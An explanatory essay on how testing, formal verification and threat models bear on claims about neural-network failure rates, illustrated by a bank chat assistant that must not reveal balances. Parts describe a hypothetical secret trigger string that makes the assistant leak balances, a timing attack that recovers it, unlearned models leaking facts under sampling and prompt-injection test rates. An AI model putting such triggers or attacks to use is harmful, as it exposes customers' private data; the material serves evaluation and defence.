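# What testing on a distribution of inputs can show about a neural network's behaviour, and why the claim needs a threat model

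## What does it mean to check a network's behaviour across a state space?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training on examples adjusts the weights, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Engineers therefore learn how a network behaves mostly by running it on inputs and counting the outputs that break some requirement. Statisticians call a source of inputs with definite frequencies, such as last month's customer messages, a distribution. When the test inputs come from such a source, the count estimates how often the network fails on inputs from it.

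Suppose a bank wants to put a chat assistant on its website. The assistant is a large language model, a network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can look up account records to answer questions. The assistant must never disclose another customer's balance, and the bank wants to know before launch whether it meets this requirement.

### States and outputs

The assistant's next message depends on the customer's latest question, the conversation so far, the bank's standing instructions and any records that a lookup has returned. Together these make up the state, and the state space, S, is the set of all states that the system could meet within a stated scope. The bank might choose to limit the scope to typed questions from customers who have logged in, or it might add uploaded documents and arbitrary strings of characters. Goodfellow and Papernot write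 in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that engineers who want a guarantee must first make this choice by defining the set of legal inputs, which is often much larger than the test set in a typical benchmark.

In the simplest case, the network is a function that assigns one output to each state. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works with language models of this kind. ARC sets the temperature, a number that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Chat products usually run at a higher temperature, so the same state can lead to different messages. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) defines a language model as a function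 from an input to a probability distribution over outputs. The probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. An evaluator with access to those probabilities can calculate the probability of any one message. But there are far too many messages that would disclose a balance to add up all their probabilities, so in practice the evaluator has to sample.

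The number of possible inputs is just as large an obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or roughly 10^470, possible messages of exactly 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. Even the possible messages of 18 tokens outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, commonly estimated at 10^80. A machine that had checked a billion messages a second since the Big Bang would have checked only about 4 × 10^26. Excluding gibberish, which makes up most of the 10^470 messages, would still leave too many to check. If only three tokens made a sensible continuation at each position, about 5 × 10^47 messages would remain. The number of states is larger still, because a state contains a history and records as well as a message.

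### Failures and graders

To count failures, the bank needs a rule that classes every output as either acceptable or a failure. For example, a message might be a failure if it states or implies the balance of an account that does not belong to this customer. Even this rule leaves some cases undecided, such as whether a lucky guess at the balance counts.

A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, applies the rule to actual outputs. For example, ARC replaces the vague event "the model writes buggy code" with the precise event that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its reply with "YES". This definition is exact, even though GPT-4 may be wrong about the bugs.

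Scholten and colleagues assume that a perfect oracle grades the outputs, which simplifies their mathematics. Real graders miss some failures and wrongly flag some acceptable outputs. A program that searches each message for other customers' balances will miss one written as "a little over four thousand pounds", and it will raise a false alarm when two customers hold the same sum. If p is the true failure rate, m the share of failures that the grader misses and a the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags, the grader will on average report a rate of p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a. When failures are rare, the grader's errors can easily outnumber them. For example, if one output in 10,000 is a failure, and the grader misses a fifth of failures and wrongly flags one acceptable output in 1,000, it will on average report about 11 failures per 10,000 outputs, about ten of them false alarms.

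In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two language models label the same responses to harmful requests as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The two graders agreed 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (a measure that discounts the agreement expected by chance). The choice of grader also changed the main result, the share of requests that drew different decisions on different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, that share was 32% with one grader and 27.3% with the other.

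### Three kinds of claim

We can write p(s) for the probability that the network fails when it is in state s. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability of a query, meaning the chance that one fixed query produces the behaviour in question when the model's answer is sampled at random. Using p(s), we can sort the claims people make after testing a network into three kinds.

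An existential claim is that a failure exists, meaning p(s) > 0 for some s in S. A single transcript in which the assistant discloses a balance shows this if the grader is right. A run of passed tests, however long, cannot refute the claim, because the failure may occur in a state that nobody tried.

The universal claim is the opposite, that p(s) = 0 for every s in S. One counterexample refutes it, but establishing it requires covering every state. The count above rules out trying them one by one, so that would take a mathematical proof about the network. Language models ordinarily give every token some probability above zero, so a model that samples from its whole vocabulary has some chance of producing any text, including balances. For such a model, the universal claim is literally false. It could be true only if the system always takes the most probable token, cuts off improbable tokens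 or filters its outputs, or if the claim is weakened to "p(s) is below some tiny bound for every s".

A distributional claim puts an upper bound ε on the probability of failure when states are drawn from a distribution D. It is written Pr[failure] ≤ ε, where Pr[failure] is the average of p(s) over states drawn from D. ARC uses nearly the same notation, with a model M, an input distribution D and a yes-or-no property C of outputs, and seeks the probability that C(M(x)) = 1. The evidence for a distributional claim is a sample from D, and a finite sample supports the claim only with a stated degree of confidence. A single failure does not refute it. If the bank claims a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 and tests 10,000 messages drawn from D, four failures would be well within the claimed rate, while forty would be strong evidence against it.

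Goodfellow and Papernot argue that testing is insufficient for security because finding n failing inputs shows only that at least n exist, whereas security requires an upper bound. They cite Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Their argument is right about the number of failing states in S, but random draws from D do support an upper bound on the failure rate under D, at some level of confidence. Goodfellow and Papernot mention such guarantees from statistical learning theory and point out that they usually cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker who writes messages to the bank's assistant is not drawing them from D, so a claim about how the assistant responds to that attacker requires a threat model, a statement of who or what chooses the inputs and with what means.

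A network can also have a low failure rate and still fail on a huge number of states. If D gave all 10^470 messages the same probability, a failure probability of one in a billion could mean that the network fails every time on 10^461 of them.

The kind of claim determines which tests are worth running. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) distinguishes software tests meant to find failures from those meant to build confidence in a program. A tester looking for failures should choose the unusual inputs most likely to cause them. Because these inputs differ from the ones a program normally receives, their failure rate doesn't estimate how often the program fails in daily use. If the bank hires people to trick the assistant and they succeed in 5% of attempts, it has established the existential claim that some inputs cause failures, but it still doesn't know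 how often the assistant fails with ordinary customers.

### Which question arrives, and which answer

In a test of the assistant, the message is drawn at random, and so is the network's answer from the many it could give to that message. Sending 1,000 different messages once each therefore measures something different from sending one message 1,000 times.

Tests at temperature zero remove most of the variation in answers, which can hide failures. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studied "unlearned" models, which developers have trained further so that they no longer reveal particular information. The case is close to the bank's. One question asks for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, which is 669. At temperature zero, models treated with three different unlearning methods produced irrelevant text, but when 64 answers were sampled from each model, all three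 gave 669 at least once. This example is weak evidence on its own, because a comparison model retrained without the material also gave 669 in its 64 attempts, and 669 is not hard to guess as the replacement for 666. The stronger evidence is that, in almost all settings across three benchmarks, the chance of at least one leak rose sharply with the number of answers sampled.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a mechanism. The most probable first token is harmless, so a model at temperature zero never starts to output the secret. Random sampling occasionally picks the first token of the sensitive text, and the model then assigns most of its probability to the rest of that text. A bank assistant with another customer's record in its state could behave in the same way. The first digit of a balance could be improbable, but the remaining digits nearly certain once it has appeared. A bank that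 tests at temperature zero and launches at temperature one has tested a different function from the one its customers will use.

Larsen's experiment shows how often a verdict can change when only the model's answer varies. He ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, and found that 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, received different labels on different runs. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones, so a tester who had run it once could have recorded any of the three results. Those 20 runs mixed four temperatures, so 8/20 is not the elicitation probability at any one of them. Even at temperature zero, where an idealised network would be strictly deterministic, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between runs, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences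 in the computing hardware and to inconsistency in the grader.

### Average and maximum

Suppose that the bank's customers send only three queries. The figures here are invented.

| Query | Share of messages under D | Elicitation probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is my current balance?" | 0.900 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| "How much is in my husband's savings account?" | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000099 |
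| "Complete this list of customers and their balances." | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.000200 |

The failure probability under D is the sum of the last column, 0.000308, or about three disclosures per 10,000 messages. This is an average weighted by how common each query is, and nearly two thirds of it comes from a query that makes up a thousandth of the traffic. The maximum for any single query is 0.2. If all three queries were equally common, the same network would have an average of 0.067, more than 200 times as high, and the maximum would still be 0.2.

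Jones and colleagues use both kinds of figure. Their worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n sampled queries, and their aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the network answers each of n queries once. For 10,000 messages drawn independently from the bank's distribution, the aggregate risk is about 95%. The worst-query risk depends on which queries are in the sample. A test of 100 messages has about a one in ten chance of including the list query, so most such tests would give a worst-query risk of 0.001 or lower.

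The table also makes it possible to separate the two sources of randomness numerically. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation that comes from the choice of questions data noise and the variation that comes from sampling answers prediction noise. By the law of total variance, the two add up:

total variance = variance of p(s) across states + average of p(s)(1 − p(s)) over states

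This form applies to a yes-or-no grader. For one graded answer to one message from the bank's distribution, the total variance is about 0.000308, with 0.000040 from the choice of message and 0.000268 from the model's choice of answer. Averaging over repeated runs of the same messages reduces only the answer part. The variation from the choice of messages remains, and a tester who only repeats a fixed list will never observe it. Wang allows one exception, where only the specific questions matter, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public. The exception doesn't apply to the bank, because its customers will send messages that aren't on a published list.

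Whether the average or the maximum matters more depends on how much harm a single failure could do. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, in which no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, in which the aim is to avoid worst-case failures. The term "acceptable" behaviour comes from work on high-stakes settings. Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, takes it from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who set two conditions for the concept. Developers can be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and also does well on average, and requiring it to always behave acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder. The standard is deliberately low because a model has to meet it in every state. Hubinger counts honest mistakes as acceptable, as well as failing to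 do anything interesting, so an assistant that mistakenly gives the wrong opening hours has performed badly but acceptably. In relaxed adversarial training, a model is trained against descriptions of situations in which it would misbehave, without anyone having to construct the inputs themselves. Hubinger wants such a method partly because the obvious alternative, making acceptability part of the score that training maximises, gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds once the inputs in use differ from those in training.

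## What can be proved about every input, or about the share of bad ones?

Trying inputs one at a time cannot establish the universal claim, but a mathematical argument can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Verification tools build such arguments by calculating limits on what a network can output over a whole range of inputs. A network with two neurons is enough to show how they work:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

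The function relu (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If any output below zero is a failure, the universal claim is that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 2].

### Bounds and splits

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each step of the network in turn. As x runs from 0 to 2, relu(x) lies in [0, 2], and x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so relu(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Their difference, f(x), must therefore lie between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, which is the interval [−1, 2]. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim, because the interval contains negative numbers. An output of −1 would need relu(x) = 0 and relu(x − 1) = 1, so x would have to be 0 and 2 at the same time. The method doesn't rule this out because it bounds the two terms separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x.

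Splitting the range at x = 1 solves the problem. For x in [0, 1], relu(x) lies in [0, 1] and relu(x − 1) is zero, so f(x) lies in [0, 1]. For x in [1, 2], relu(x) lies in [1, 2] and relu(x − 1) lies in [0, 1], so f(x) lies in [0, 2]. Neither interval for f(x) contains a negative number, and the two pieces cover every input, so this proves the claim without running the network on any individual input.

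More advanced tools use sloping lines as bounds, so the bounds depend on x. On [0, 2], relu(x) equals x, and relu(x − 1) is never above the line x/2. Therefore f(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative, and the proof needs no split.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. Bounds alone are sound but incomplete, as the interval [−1, 2] shows. Adding splits can make the method complete for relu networks, because a relu is linear on each side of zero. Once a piece is small enough that no relu's input crosses zero, the whole network is linear on that piece.

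The difficulty is the number of pieces, since n relus whose inputs could be positive or negative give up to 2^n combinations. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, has 300 relus in each network, and so up to 2 × 10^90 combinations per network. Many of these correspond to no input, and a good bound can settle many others at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case.

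There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a relu network fails on any input in a given range, where a linear condition on the output defines failure. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, in this case by running the network on one failing input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks, and Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, point out that each solution of a puzzle corresponds to exactly one failing input. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

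### What current tools verify

Developers of these tools compete every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each problem has a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank 13 tools on 3,618 problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven. α,β-CROWN, which combines sloping bounds with splitting, won in both years.

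Five of the 2026 benchmarks show the range of sizes. The time limits are averages, worked out from the total time allowed.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input numbers | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| ViT | Image classification by a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
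| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |

Entrants vote on which benchmarks to include, so a benchmark's place on this list doesn't mean that any tool solved all of its problems. The transformers have the same basic design as language models, but their proposers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. The smallest language model in Larsen's experiment has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 90,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers.

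In most of the image problems, the tool must prove that the network keeps the same classification when every number in one tested image changes by at most a small amount ε. This set of permitted changes is a simple threat model. In the ViT benchmark, ε is 1/255, or one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Each of the image's 3,072 numbers can then take up to three values, so a single proof covers as many as 10^1465 images, far more than anyone could test. But that is less than one in 10^5932 of the more than 10^7398 possible images of that size. Proofs for 100 photographs cover every permitted image in 100 tiny regions, and any conclusion about the next photograph is still an inference from a sample. The share of problems solved is a poor basis for that inference, because the proposers removed images that were too easy to verify, along with most of those for which they could find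 a counterexample.

The ACAS Xu properties come closer to covering a whole state space. One of them applies to every situation in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and limits the score the network may give to the advice "clear of conflict". Proving such a claim is feasible because five numbers describe the entire situation.

A proof's validity also depends on rounding and on whether the verifier works correctly. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but computers round them, so whether a borderline case satisfies the property may depend on the software that runs the network. Larsen found that some verdicts changed between runs even at temperature zero, partly because of rounding, which suggests that the same issue would affect a language model. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition rules so that a counterexample no longer counts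 against another tool's proof if it breaks the property only within a small numerical tolerance. Verifiers can also have bugs, which is why wrong answers carry such a heavy penalty. The developers of vibecheck, which came second, wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### Proving a bound on a probability

Proof can also support a distributional claim. Suppose every x in [0, 2] is equally likely and any output below 0.5 is a failure. The probability of an acceptable output, P(f(x) ≥ 0.5), is 0.75, because f reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5 and never drops below it after that. A verifier can bound this probability more and more tightly by calculating plain intervals for smaller and smaller pieces of [0, 2]. A piece is safe if its whole interval is at least 0.5, unsafe if its whole interval is below 0.5, and otherwise undecided. The total probability of the safe pieces is a lower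 bound on P(f(x) ≥ 0.5), and one minus the total for the unsafe pieces is an upper bound.

| Step | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | none | none | [0, 2] | 0 to 1 |
| Two halves | none | none | [0, 1], [1, 2] | 0 to 1 |
| Four quarters | [0.5, 2] | none | [0, 0.5] | 0.75 to 1 |
| Split [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 2] | [0, 0.25] | [0.25, 0.5] | 0.75 to 0.875 |
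| Split [0.25, 0.5] | [0.5, 2] | [0, 0.375] | [0.375, 0.5] | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

Each further split halves the gap, and eight more would bring it to about 0.00024. Unlike an estimate from a sample or a heuristic estimate from the network's activations, the range is certain, provided that x follows the stated distribution. The sorting into safe and unsafe pieces doesn't depend on the distribution, so if half of all inputs fell in [0, 0.25], the same pieces would prove a failure probability of at least 0.5.

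Marzari and colleagues use this kind of splitting to count the inputs that violate a property. Their exact algorithm runs an ordinary verifier twice on each region, once to look for a failing input and once for an acceptable one. If it finds both, it cuts the region in half and repeats. In their small worked example, with two inputs rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of 10,201 inputs (87.7%) fail. Counting is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The exact count took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 relus, and with five inputs it did not finish within 24 hours.

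The approximate algorithm, CountingProVe, splits a region so that sampled failures fall evenly on both sides, keeps one side at random and repeats until the region is small enough for an exact count. It then scales the count back up. Because an unlucky choice of sides could make the result too high, it divides the result by 2^β and keeps the lowest of t runs. The chance that this lower bound exceeds the true failure rate is at most 2^(−βt), or 0.8% for β = 0.02 and t = 350. Running the algorithm on the acceptable inputs gives an upper bound on the failure rate. For one ACAS Xu network, it took four hours to find that between 2.35% and 5.22% of inputs violate the property about "clear of conflict". These percentages give every input equal weight, so they measure how much of the input space fails rather than how often an aircraft would encounter a failure.

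Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, work with inputs that follow a normal distribution. They divide the input space into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, and classify each as safe, unsafe or undecided. Their method chooses where to split a box by sampling points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, so it makes fewer splits in regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On nine ACAS Xu networks, it left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after one to six and a half minutes of parallel computation. A controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and only 100 ReLUs, was much harder, with 8% to 65% left undecided, depending on the network and property.

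Those gaps are too wide to prove that failures are rare. The best ACAS Xu result puts the probability of safe behaviour between 98.5% and 100%, which is consistent with one failure in 70 uses or with none. To prove that the bank's assistant fails at most once in a million messages, a verifier would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability undecided.

When a network has many inputs, it can be better to split on its neurons than on its inputs. In the two-neuron example, f(x) = x when x − 1 is negative, and f(x) = 1 otherwise. These two cases contribute 0.25 and 0.5 to P(f(x) ≥ 0.5), so one split gives exactly 0.75. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) apply the idea to larger networks, always splitting the case with the widest gap between its probability bounds. They added random noise to inputs that a network had classified correctly and checked whether the classification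 would survive with a probability of at least 95%. Within two minutes, the better of their two versions settled the question for 57% of problems on the CIFAR-100 networks from VNN-COMP 2025 and for 99.8% on safeNLP. An earlier method that splits the inputs settled 7% and 41.5%. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, splitting the inputs settled 92% of problems, compared with 48% for splitting on neurons.

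Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound and complete when it calculates the probability of each case exactly. But in their experiments they estimated these probabilities by random sampling to save time, so the results hold with high statistical confidence rather than certainty. The results also concern noise around single inputs, not the full range of inputs a network would receive in use.

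### The specification problem

Any proof about a network's failures requires a formula for failure, even with unlimited computing power. In VNN-COMP, a property is a combination of inequalities on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. The bank could write a formula for "the message contains the digits of another customer's balance", but it would miss a balance written in words. "Discloses harmful information" has no formula over tokens, because whether a text is harmful depends on what it means, who reads it and what they already know. The set of inputs is also hard to specify. A box around 30 numbers that represent a sentence is easy to define, but it may contain points that correspond to no sentence and may leave out paraphrases.

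One way round this is to let a second network define failure. VNN-COMP's cGAN benchmark contains networks that generate camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance. No simple formula over pixels expresses "a vehicle 20 metres away", so the benchmark adds a network that estimates the distance from the image, and the tools must prove that the estimate is close to the request. The bank could similarly attach a grader to its assistant and try to prove that, for every input, the grader never flags the assistant's message. But that proof would be about the assistant and the grader together. If the grader misses even one way of disclosing a balance, the proof can be correct while the assistant still discloses balances in that way. An evaluator can adjust a failure rate estimated from random tests for the grader's known miss rate, but can't adjust a universal proof like this, because the disclosures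 that the grader misses may be exactly the ones that remain.

### Is certification impossible?

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses two theorems to argue that nobody can formally certify an AI system's alignment over an open-ended or unbounded set of inputs. Alignment here means meeting some mathematically defined standard of good behaviour. According to Agarwal, no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system.

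Under one theorem, a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable. For relu networks, this follows from the NP-completeness result if P ≠ NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what a program computes for every program. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't cover deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision, which leaves NP-hardness as the relevant obstacle. But NP-hardness applies to procedures that must give the right verdict on every possible network, so it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular network, especially one that its developers designed to be easy to verify.

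The other theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, because it can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that outputs 1 when x exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, for x between 0 and 1. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values. A tester who has tried no input in that gap cannot tell the systems apart, so a sound tester has to reject both, including the aligned one. Any n queries leave some gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

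This argument is sound for testers who see only outputs, but under Agarwal's definition, a verification procedure receives the system itself. A verifier that can read θ would certify the first system and reject the second without trying any inputs. The two-neuron network shows that this can also work on an unbounded domain. Its output f(x) is 0 if x is at most 0, x if x is between 0 and 1, and 1 if x is greater than 1, so three cases are enough to prove that f(x) stays in [0, 1] for every real number x. The theorem therefore doesn't hold for verifiers that inspect the network. Agarwal's claim that the two barriers are independent also fails, because if P = NP, a verifier with access to the weights could settle in polynomial time the questions that Katz and colleagues studied, even though each covers infinitely many inputs.

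Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 relus. Interval bounds certified a region covering 49% of the intended safe area but not one covering 64%. Agarwal takes this as confirmation that completeness has to fail, but the area is bounded and the method used no splits, so the result resembles the one for the interval [−1, 2] in the first example. Splitting would either have completed the proof or narrowed the search for a real violation. Agarwal's practical advice still holds despite these objections. It recommends that any safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs and specification it covers, and what it leaves out.

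### The case for universal proof

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, holds that only a universally quantified argument, one that begins "for every state", can rule out failures in states that nobody has tested. His argument is strong where a single failure would be catastrophic.

Dalrymple proposes proving an upper bound on the probability of failure, rather than proving that failure is impossible. The bound is relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. The two-neuron example is a simple case in which the world model is that x is uniform on [0, 2], and the verifier proves that, under that model, the probability of failure is at most 0.25. A richer model could include sequences of actions and their consequences, and could describe uncertain parts of the world with ranges of probabilities.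 The proof would cover everything the model allows, so any remaining doubt would be about the model and the specification, which people could inspect and criticise.

Critics object that such model checking is infeasible. For the bank, the world model would have to describe what customers and fraudsters might type, what their documents might contain and how a disclosure could happen over a long conversation. The number of states multiplies with every new variable, and current methods leave most of the probability undecided even for one rocket controller with nine inputs. Simplifying the model makes the calculation easier but may remove the situations in which the assistant would fail.

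AI systems could find the proofs, and a small, trusted program could check them. This would reduce the need to trust the system that wrote the proof, but it wouldn't guarantee that a short proof exists. A single failing input is a short proof that a claim about every input is false. No known kind of short proof works for all true claims of this sort about ReLU networks. If the complexity classes NP and co-NP differ, as most theorists expect, some of these claims have no short proof in any system whose proofs are quick to check.

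A more modest option is to prove something about the software around the network. The bank could verify that its lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's records. This claim covers every input to the tool, which is ordinary code, and engineers can specify it exactly. If it holds, the assistant can disclose another customer's balance only by guessing it or getting it from another source, such as its training data or an uploaded document.

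## What does a threat model settle, and what does a claim lack without one?

A threat model states which failures matter, as well as who or what chooses the inputs and with what means. The term comes from computer security, where an attacker usually chooses the inputs. But the bank needs a threat model for its ordinary customers too, because a failure rate has no definite meaning until the bank says where the messages come from.

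### The parts of a threat model

The bank might write two threat models for the same assistant, one for everyday use and one for fraud. A claim covering both would also need a way to combine the two risks.

| Part | Everyday use | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Customers like last month's | A criminal who wants one person's balance |
| Knowledge | What a typical customer knows | The victim's name and address, and how similar assistants work |
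| Access | A logged-in chat window | A logged-in chat window and document uploads |
| Number of attempts | A million messages a month | 1,000 messages before the bank blocks the account |
| States in scope | Typed messages in English | Any text or document that the site accepts |
| Failures that matter | Disclosing any other customer's balance | Disclosing the victim's balance, even roughly |
| Safeguards switched on | Restricted lookups and an output filter | Restricted lookups only, in case the criminal evades the filter |

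Inputs can also arise by chance, for example when scanning software garbles an uploaded letter. The assistant creates some inputs itself. If it looks up the wrong record, that record stays in its state for the rest of the conversation. This matters most for agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Most of an agent's state can be the results of its own earlier steps, so two agents that start the same task may soon face quite different inputs.

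The bank shouldn't just copy the list of failures from its design requirements. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that safety is about harm to others, and that a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its designers intended. The bank's rule covers only other customers' balances. If a violent partner picks up a customer's unlocked phone and asks for the balance, the assistant will answer correctly and the grader will pass the answer, but the customer may be harmed.

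### One secret string

Suppose the assistant discloses a balance whenever a message contains one secret string of 12 lowercase letters, and never otherwise. There are 26^12, or about 9.5 × 10^16, possible strings.

| What the assistant receives | Probability of a failure |
|---|---|
| One string chosen at random | about 10^−17 |
| A million different strings chosen at random | about 10^−11 |
| A message from someone who knows the string | 1 |

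The network is the same in each row, and all three figures are correct. A report that gave the assistant's failure probability as 10^−17 would badly mislead the bank if a dismissed employee remembered the string.

Small changes in what the attacker can do also matter. A message of 1,011 letters contains 1,000 overlapping strings of 12 letters, so a million messages of that length can test up to a billion strings. That raises the attacker's chance of success to about 10^−8. A threat model that limits the number of messages should therefore also limit their length.

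The figure for random strings doesn't apply to ordinary customers either, because they don't type letters at random. If the secret string were the 12-letter word "unauthorised", the probability for a random string would still be 10^−17, but the assistant would fail every time a customer reported an unauthorised payment.

Khlaaf objects to measuring software safety with metrics developed for random hardware failures, such as a part's average time between breakdowns. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design. The secret string triggers a failure of this kind, since it works every time. The failure can still have a probability because it is random which messages arrive, and for the same reason nobody can calculate that probability from the software alone.

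### From one distribution to every input

Mathematically, a threat model specifies one distribution, a family of distributions or a set of inputs. One distribution leads to a distributional claim, and a set of inputs leads to a universal claim. For a family, the claim must hold even for the worst member, so it states that Pr[failure] ≤ ε for every distribution in the family.

The earlier example with three queries shows how much the choice matters. The failure probability was 0.000308 when requests for a list of customers made up 0.1% of messages. Suppose the bank thinks this share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, with simple balance queries making up the difference. In the worst distribution in this family, list requests make up 1% of messages and the failure probability is about 0.0021, almost seven times as high. If the family contains every possible mix of the three queries, the worst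 mix consists entirely of list requests, and the failure probability is 0.2. General inequalities limit how far the probability can rise when a distribution changes by a given amount.

The worst distribution over any set of states puts all its weight on the worst state, so a bound that holds for every distribution on A is the same as a bound on p(s) for every state s in A. Claims can therefore range from a claim about a single distribution to the universal claim, which covers every state in A.

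The same scheme can cover an attacker who holds a conversation, even though the attacker's messages don't come from a fixed distribution. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next message, given the replies so far. Each strategy produces a distribution over whole conversations with the assistant, and the family contains the distribution for every strategy that the attacker's access and number of attempts allow.

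The attacker's knowledge is harder to express. One possible strategy is to send the secret string immediately. This strategy exists mathematically even if nobody knows the string, so the worst-case probability of success over all strategies is always 1. Cryptographers avoid this problem by treating the secret as random and averaging a strategy's success rate over all possible secrets. For a single guess, that average is again about 10^−17.

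### Many attempts

If one draw from D causes a failure with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in k draws is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

Pr[at least one failure in k draws] ≤ p + p + … + p = k·p

The sum can be too large, because it counts a run with two failures twice, but it can't be too small. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each one, taken alone, follows D. For example, a million different random strings are not independent, since no string appears twice. But each one alone is equally likely to be any of the 26^12 possible strings, so the bound of 10^6 × 10^−17 = 10^−11 holds.

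The bound is useful only when k·p is well below 1. For p = 0.000308 and 100 messages, the bound is 3.1%, and the exact figure for independent draws is 3.0%. For 10,000 messages, the bound is 3.08, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The bound fails for an attacker who adapts, because the later messages no longer follow D. Suppose the assistant replies slightly more slowly for each correct letter at the start of a guess at the secret string. The attacker can try all 26 letters in the first position, keep the one with the slowest reply and move on to the next position. This takes at most 26 × 12 = 312 guesses and always succeeds, although k·p for 312 random guesses is only about 3 × 10^−15. Only the last reply reveals a balance, so a grader that checks for balances would flag none of the earlier ones. If all wrong guesses produced identical replies with the same delay,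 the attacker could only rule out the strings already tried, and k·p would still be an upper limit on the chance of success, averaged over all possible secrets.

A published result about attacks must therefore include the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, reports a test with 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan. These attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt is a draw from the same pool of attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at most 15 times the average chance of success in one attempt, so that average is at least 8.5% divided by 15, or about 0.57%. The bank still can't work out from these figures what a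 fraudster could achieve with 1,000 attempts, adjusting each one to the last reply.

### Established ways of stating a scope

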